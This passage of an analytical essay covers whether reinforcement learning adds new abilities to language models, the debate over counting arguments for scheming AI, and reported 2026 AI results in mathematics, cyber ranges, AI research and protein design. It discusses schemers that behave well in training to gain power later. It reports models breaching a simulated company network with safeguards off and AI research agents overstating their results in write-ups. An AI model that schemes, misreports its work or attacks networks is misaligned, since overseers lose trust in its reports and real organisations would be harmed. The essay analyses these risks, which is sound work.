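During training, the model's first-try accuracy nearly tripled, but the number of problems it could solve within 256 tries fell by about 43. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

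Their results include exceptions, such as a model trained briefly with the Reinforce++ algorithm, which slightly beat the base model at 256 tries on all three sets of problems. Lucky guesses are a bigger worry. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions in which the base model got the hardest AIME problems right, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by luck.

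Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. It raised pass@k at every k, so the small model could learn the extra ability that RLVR hadn't produced.

### Problems gained and lost

An overall score can hide changes in which problems a model solves. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared which problems models solved before and after RLVR, allowing up to 16,384 tries in some cases.

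| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of this turnover must be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will succeed in one run and fail in the next. But luck alone would make gains and losses about equal. It could explain a split of 16 to 23, but 48 to 175 is far too uneven.

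The AIME results are weaker evidence. With 8,192 tries per problem, one base model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and its trained version solved 25. Random guessing would probably have solved all 30, so scores after that many tries are little evidence of reasoning. But the losses also appear on other kinds of task. On puzzles about counting legs, the trained model was right 28 percent of the time on the first try, against 4 percent for its base model. After 1,024 tries, the base model had solved 40 percent of the puzzles and the trained model 30 percent.

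*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It treats a model as a set of strategies, each used with some probability. Training multiplies each probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success and τ grows with training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose strategy A solves 60 percent of problems, strategy B solves the other 40 percent, and the model starts out using each half the time. By the time τ reaches 20, the model uses A 98 percent of the time. Pass@1 has risen from 50 to 60 percent, but pass@10 has fallen from 99.9 to 67 percent because the model rarely tries B.

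Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve. He concludes that reinforcement can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. This conclusion follows partly from his assumptions that the list of strategies is fixed, so the model can't invent one, and that the model uses the same mixture of strategies for every problem. A real model can learn to use each strategy on the problems that need it. Liu shows that the losses disappear in an idealised case where the model learns a separate mixture for each problem.

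### Abilities that look new

Other researchers have trained models to solve problems that the base model never solved in testing. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) made puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots, and wrote a new programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen the solutions before. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 tries at each, but solved all of them after training.

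Ordinary RLVR failed here because every answer got a reward of zero. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, and then it suddenly learned the method.

Partial credit can make a search far shorter. Guessing the twenty-character password to the locked file is hopeless, but 1,900 tries would be enough if the file reported after each guess how many characters were in the right place. Many programming and engineering tasks give this kind of feedback.

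It is unclear whether the puzzle-solving ability was new. The base model failed 12,800 times in a row, so its average chance of success was probably below 1 in 4,000, but it may not have been zero. The same uncertainty applies to *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which reports that a model trained with RL solved problems that the original model "rarely solved" even with many more samples.

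Improving small skills can also produce what looks like a new skill. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, so 128 tries will almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the whole solution works 36 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new lines of reasoning in roughly this way. For judging danger, the rise from one in a million to about one in three matters more than whether the result counts as a new ability or an old one made frequent.

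Models don't always learn to combine skills during RL. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models did learn new skills by combining old ones. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations didn't improve, while one that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy, even after RL had worked well on familiar problems.

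### Why the results differ

The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers control all of the model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems of various lengths. On problems with up to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had learned. RL worked less well with easier training problems, from which the model learned little, or with much harder ones, which it almost never solved.

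They also tested whether skills carry over to problems with a different story, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL transferred the skills when problems of the new kind made up 1 percent of the model's original training data, but not when they made up 0.1 percent or were absent.

So the disagreement is partly about which problems researchers choose. Base models have already seen a great deal of mathematics and programming, so there is less left to discover within a few hundred tries. Forgetting also explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on either easy or hard mathematics problems. On a set of olympiad problems, its pass@128 went from 68.8 percent to 66.4 percent after the easy problems and to 69.9 percent after the hard ones. When they trained four times as long on the hard problems,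 the model kept getting better at problems the base model had never solved, but its overall score fell because it was losing easier ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems a model is most at risk of forgetting are those the base model solves only occasionally.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that what a model learned before RL sets a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve. That goes further than their evidence, because a plateau in one training run may only mean that this method had stopped finding anything new on these problems.

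### Counting the models that fit

Training also selects among possible models, since a great many different networks would do equally well on the same data. Some people argue that one dangerous kind of model is likely to result because there are so many versions of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). By a schemer he means a model that behaves well in training as a way of getting power later. The argument runs:

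1. To do well in training, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it whatever it wants.
3. So among the possible models that do well in training, more are schemers than not.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. A network that has learned the right pattern must give specific answers on new data, while one that overfits, or only memorises its training examples, can give any answers. There are far more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that is useless on new data.

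Neural networks can memorise their training examples, but training on correctly labelled data also teaches them to handle new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on 50,000 pictures with random labels, and it learned every label. When they trained the same kind of network on the correct labels, it classified more than 80 percent of new pictures correctly.

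The count can be badly misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose a simple rule labels each of the 1,024 ten-bit strings 0 or 1, and a network is trained on 100 of those labels. The other 924 labels could be anything, so 2^924 functions, or about 10^278, fit the training data, and only one of them is the rule. If training chose among these functions at random, the network would do no better than chance on the remaining strings.

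Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or network settings instead of functions, because a simple function can be written in many more ways than a complex one. Suppose we generate programs from random bits. If the rule takes 30 bits to write, the probability of generating it is 2^-30. A program that lists all 1,024 labels at random matches the 100 known ones with probability 2^-100 at most. The rule is therefore at least 2^70, or about 10^21, times as likely as all the matching lists combined. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks learn the pattern.

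But this correction also weakens the case for schemers. If there are a million possible goals and specifying one takes 20 bits, each goal gets about a millionth of the probability, and all of them together get no more than a single goal that needed no specifying. The number of goals therefore cancels out, and the comparison depends on whether a model that wants something else and works out that it should behave well takes fewer bits to specify than one that simply wants what its trainers reward. Hubinger has argued that the schemer could be simpler, since its goal can be very simple. Carlsmith thought any such saving would probably be small compared with the size of a large model.

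Belrose and Pope's comparison also has a weakness. Researchers test networks on new data, which is how they know that networks don't usually overfit. A schemer would do well on those tests too, as long as it believed that behaving well still served its purpose, so networks' good results on them are not much evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill from a long list. If they are right, there are no such goals to count in the second premise.

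Critics of the counting argument are right, at least, that the number of possible schemers doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Counting gives the right odds for a shuffled pack of cards because shuffling makes every order equally likely. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so it could produce a rare kind every time or never produce a common one. Nobody knows well enough which solutions it favours to say how often it would produce a schemer.

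Carlsmith didn't rely on the strict count either. He preferred a version he called "hazy." There seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think it won't happen. He put the chance at about 25 percent if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. He based that figure on his overall judgment of many arguments, not a count of models.

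## What AI systems have found and failed to find

Nobody knows yet how often training would produce a schemer, but we have a good record of what trained models have found when people asked them to search. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for up to 167 years and broke into the hardest simulated company network that British government testers had built. They did much worse when researchers asked them to invent a better way to train AI.

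Part of the difference lies in how easily anyone can tell a good candidate from a bad one. Suppose each candidate costs g to produce and c to check, and has a chance p of being right. A search then needs about 1/p candidates on average, so a success costs about

(g + c)/p

A program that checks proofs makes c tiny. If it also works on unfinished proofs, it raises p, since the system can give up a bad idea early. But a small c isn't enough by itself. Checking a guess at the forgotten password takes almost no effort, but p is far too small for the search to succeed. If nobody can check the candidates, a system might produce the right answer without anyone noticing.

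### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if you choose the unit well. If the unit is five grid steps, each point deep inside the grid has 12 others at that distance. Four lie along the grid lines, and the other eight are three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Bigger grids allow units that put even more points at the right distance from each other, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that if the largest possible number of pairs is written as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

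In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be 0.014, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026). Even with 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25, so nobody could have found the counterexample by having a computer draw arrangements and count the pairs.

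The model used algebraic number theory (OpenAI, 2026). According to the newsletter Natural20, the construction starts from a structure with far more hidden symmetry than a grid, uses the symmetries to make many pairs of points whose differences have magnitude one, and projects everything back into the plane. Number theorists already knew much of this theory, but people who worked on the geometry problem hadn't realised it applied. Many of them also believed Erdős was right, so they had little reason to look for a counterexample.

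Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the outside mathematicians who verified the proof, thought AI systems have an advantage because they can work for longer in difficult territory "without getting overwhelmed". Both remarks suggest that the model searched through combinations of known methods for longer than a person would.

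### A map that sends three points to one place

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. Such a map might turn three complex numbers x, y and z into three new ones, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together can't land in the same place. According to the conjecture, points that are far apart can't either.

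On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. If u stands for 1 + xy, the three new numbers are

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

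y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant is −2 everywhere, though this takes longer to work out. Ramos and colleagues also confirmed the example with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

The mathematician Terence Tao concluded in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18, and about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero for it to be constant. A general map of this kind has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three polynomials. The coefficients in this one are all whole numbers between −12 and 12, but even within that range there are about 10^503 maps to try.

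Tao then showed where the example comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes to L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. But suppose L's root is different from both of Q's. A slight change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, and it is still clear which root belongs to L, so no other pair close to (L, Q) gives the same cubic, apart from trivial rescaling.

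The conjecture ruled out this behaviour, but L and Q have five coefficients between them, and the map has to start from ordinary three-dimensional space, so Tao imposed two equations. The first keeps L's root different from Q's roots and removes the rescaling, and the second fixes a combination of the cubic's coefficients. Apart from symmetries, there are only three ways to choose the second equation. One of them leaves a set that a polynomial change of variables turns into ordinary space, and the resulting map is essentially Fable's. Tao said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why that choice works.

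The counterexample is one of 10^503 candidates in one description of the problem and one of three in another, so a search that finds the second description needs hardly any luck. Mathematicians worked this out after Fable found the counterexample, so it doesn't show how Fable searched.

### A proof too long to read

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which would tell mathematicians a lot about how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Claude did improve a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. It tested 650 ideas, according to *Anthropic AI model advances understanding of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026),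 and used 60 sub-agents, or helper copies, and 31 million tokens, according to 0dev's *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several checking programs.

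Nobody has a readable version of the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one person would need about ten working years to read it. Without a mechanical check, a correct proof of this length would have been nearly useless, because nobody could have told it from an incorrect one.

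Mechanical checking only recently became fast. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. OpenAI translated the 166-page proof into Lean in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to do the same, assuming that a textbook page takes a working week and a page of research takes 20 times as long.

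AI systems can also use the checker while they search. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a language model proposes ways to prove something and Lean verifies each step. It solved nine of Erdős's open problems. Someone still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, but this can take little work. In October, for example, an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, and that statement is nine lines long in Lean.

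Few people expected the Riemann proof. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams, and professional forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Experts can evidently misjudge what a search will find as badly as they misjudge what is physically possible. AI may not have been necessary, though. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared his own work on the hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians, but he hadn't finished writing it up. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced Masullo's proof hours after Alpöge announced his, and mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft.

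### The problems they failed to solve

News reports mostly cover successes, so they are a poor guide to how often a search succeeds. In August OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten major open problems. OpenAI admitted to failures on other problems but didn't say how many, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that "the missing number is the denominator". theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems.

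In October OpenAI published a much larger set of results and said how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release. For an earlier comparison, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports the full record of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on a set of problems in 2025.

| Search | Problems tried | Results |
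|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 small improvements on the best known result, 36 ties, 8 worse |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 solved |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 with results, of which about 234 solved in full |

In October the model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems and fully solved about 6 percent. Most of the partial results were proofs of special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just disproving false conjectures. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the model's proofs and repaired 14 others.

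According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put at very roughly $100 to $1,000. At a success rate of 9 percent, if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about 11 times that, or between $1,000 and $11,000. That success rate is therefore good enough when failures are cheap and a computer can recognise them.

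The 4,000 problems are closer to a fair sample than the cases from physics, because OpenAI counted the failures too. But a failure shows only that one model didn't succeed with a limited amount of computation. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was among the failures in August but was solved in November. A better test would fix the list of problems before anyone knows which ones a model can solve. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark launched in July that comes close to this. Each model gets four attempts at each of a set of unsolved problems, and programs check the answers.

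Older models could have produced some of the August results, but nobody had asked them to. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, Sol and Fable, could prove one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. In these cases the missing step was the fifth, that somebody makes the attempt. However, people are much more likely to try a model on a problem when they know it has a solution, so the older models' later success doesn't mean that someone would have tried them on it anyway.

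### A simulated company network

Breaking into a computer network is less tidy than proving a theorem, but the attacker can quickly see whether it has gained access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks they can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute thinks a person would need about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 out of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

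The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

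Such a sudden change, from never succeeding to always succeeding, can happen because small gains on each step have a large effect over a long task. Over 32 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent raises the overall success rate from about 3 percent to 72 percent. An earlier model's failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the next model will fail, especially if the earlier one completed most of the steps.

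Three conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, and no security team was defending the network. The lack of a security team matters most for what would happen outside the test, because defenders who notice an intruder can shut it out. Without them, an attacker who makes a mistake loses only time. Twelve successes in a row show only that the model's success rate under these conditions is probably above 78 percent.

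Other tests of the same generation of models found limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 percent in the first three categories and also failed every Elite challenge.

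*When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026), by the British technology ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned in June that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix flaws in real systems. The Centre nevertheless responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

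OpenAI can rate a model's cyber capability "Critical" for, among other things, being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. When OpenAI first discussed Astra, it said it could not rule this out. The AI Security Institute says the Zero Energy result supports a Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems right for finding a way into a target, but how well the models would do against people trying to stop them is still unknown.

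### Research without a quick check

Anyone can test a new method of training AI, but each test takes time and money because it requires training a model and measuring the result. A small improvement may also be luck. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models' experiments cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

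Both models' write-ups overstated their results. A proof checker catches this sort of error at once, because a Lean proof with a false step doesn't pass. In research on training methods, someone has to read the write-up, look at the experiments and perhaps rerun them.

Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. The agents could quickly test whether their code ran, but they had no program to test whether an experiment answered the question, which is a matter of judgment.

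Slow feedback may be only part of the explanation. Epoch AI asked for a new idea, while the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture combined existing methods. The models were also weaker than the best now available. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on Zero Energy, where feedback was quick, but its successors succeeded every time. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results give little evidence about whether models can invent one. The sample is also small, with only two questions and one training method.

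Claude Fable's results are hard to explain by general ability alone. A model from that family helped find a counterexample that mathematicians had missed for 87 years, but a model from the same family made almost no progress with a method that human researchers had just invented.

### Proteins in the laboratory

No computer program can predict with certainty whether a new protein will bind to its target, so someone has to make the protein and test it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets the researchers tried. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

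About 11 percent of the designs worked, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tests ten has a 69 percent chance of at least one success, and testing 26 raises that to 95 percent. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tests to reach the same 95 percent. In the formula for the cost of a success, a higher p can make up for a large c.

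But a useful protein has to do more than bind. A medicine also has to be safe, last long enough in the body and reach the right tissue. If there were three such further requirements, each as hard to meet as binding and independent of the others, only about 1 design in 7,000 would bind and meet all three. Testing for them is also much slower than testing for binding. The real odds could be better, because a designer can aim for several properties at once, or worse, because improving one property may spoil another.

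### How much this says about dangerous capabilities

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams quotes him and thinks this might be right but could also be totally wrong, because models that solve the hardest mathematical problems might still be unable to plan a wedding.

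The mathematical results are most convincing as a canary for dangers that consist of software. An attacker can run a program as soon as a model has written it, and loses very little from failed attempts on a private copy of the target. Much the same conditions made the mathematics possible. They also suit training with checkable rewards, so developers can keep making models better at such tasks. A person who had seen only the mathematical results of 2026 would have had good reason to expect something like the Zero Energy result.

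For dangers that need physical experiments, the mathematical results are weaker evidence than hit rates like the 11 percent for proteins. A model can't make cells grow faster, but it can cut the number of experiments by choosing better candidates. With enough understanding, people sometimes skip the test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a bomb of that design, because its physicists were confident that it would work. But they had a theory and years of measurements to rely on, and for many biological questions no comparable theory exists. Anyone who wanted to use one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin would also have to trust a design that had never been fully tested, because nobody can try out a weapon that ends civilization and then improve it.

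Plans that need many people are even less like theorems. No checker can verify that a group will go along with a plan, and a failed attempt can warn everyone else. If a plot needs 100 people to keep a secret, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of doing so, the chance that they all keep it is only 37 percent. With 1,000 people, it is about 1 in 23,000. A model's success in mathematics is almost no evidence that it could improve those odds by persuading people.

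A model can sometimes replace the people a plot would otherwise need. Someone who wanted to break into a company's network used to need either years of practice or skilled accomplices, who might refuse or talk to the police. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network at a median cost of $168. A plot that also needs a laboratory still depends on people for most of the physical work, and any one of them can refuse.

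## Possible technologies that people built late or not at all

The last step of the inference is that somebody tries and keeps trying. Some writers think that, given enough people and time, somebody always will. Their oldest evidence is how often two or more people have independently made the same discovery.

### Discoveries made more than once

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so discoveries made only once are the ones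 that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them independently.

Two years later, Merton (1963) added a less-quoted caution in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. We usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders paid only one or two teams to work on a problem, he wrote, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

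A list of multiple discoveries also can't show how many ideas people missed. Suppose each discoverable idea gets one discoverer on average, and the discoveries are independent. Then 26 percent of the ideas get two or more discoverers, 37 percent get exactly one, and 37 percent get none. A historian would find many multiple discoveries even though people had missed more than a third of the ideas.

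Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in a database of 40 million papers. They counted influential papers as versions of one discovery if they displaced the same earlier work, as Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's papers both did with one by Kurt Gödel. A few discoveries had many versions and most had few, which doesn't fit Merton's model, in which independent discoveries occur at a steady rate. Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. But for a given average number of discoverers per idea, a more uneven spread leaves more ideas with none. Their measure can also count different discoveries as one, since two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery. And it can miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the standard index of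 disruptiveness can hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other.

To measure how often people independently make the same discovery, researchers need a sample of all ideas, including the dull ones. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests that this happens to about 2.5 percent of projects by the time they are finished. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure in a shared databank, and 2.9 percent of the proteins there had more than one independent discoverer. The figure for American patents was only about 0.02 percent.

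Clancy then asks what happens if a scientist drops an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10 percent, which would lower the chance of a 20-year gap to 12 percent.

Important inventions have several inventors much more often. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found more than one attempt or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. But his list includes only things that somebody invented, so we can't use it to estimate how many important inventions people missed. Having the idea may also not be enough.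 Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied to patent its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time.

When war or politics separates scientists, the two sides work on partly different problems. Clancy describes research finding that during the First World War, citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent and the two sides' topics became less similar each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on problems of that type.

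Somebody will probably try to build a technology when many people can see in advance that it is worth having, as they can with AI systems that do valuable work. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cheap way to end civilization, because very few people want one, but researchers could find one while looking for something else.

### From fission to the bomb

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a possible technology that people built almost at once. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. The United States tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery. Physicists in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan had also looked into making one.

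The war greatly sped up the development of the bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, and the American government paid for it partly because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German army knew the same basic physics, but in 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to matter and gave up control of the German project. If Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in 1932, during the Depression and before Hitler took power, the bomb might well have taken much longer to build.

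Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than people expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, although many others could build them. Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made.

### Competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a more general reason to expect the attempt. He argues that military and economic competition can push societies towards certain technologies whatever their members want. A society gains on its rivals when it adopts a technology that brings wealth or power, and the rivals then copy it, fall behind or get conquered. Over long periods, the technologies that remain are mostly those that helped their users compete.

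Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who had united Japan and restricted foreign contact, Japanese gunsmiths made few guns and hardly improved them for two centuries. This restraint lasted as long as Japan had no serious rivals. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rearmed within a few decades.

Dafoe limits the argument to large-scale trends, long periods and strong competition, and it is convincing within those limits. But competition can only spread what somebody has already tried. It also gives no advantage to a weapon that would destroy whoever used it. It may still favour the research that leads to such a weapon because, as Nielsen argued, the same biology is useful for medicine.

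### Is the future of AI already written?

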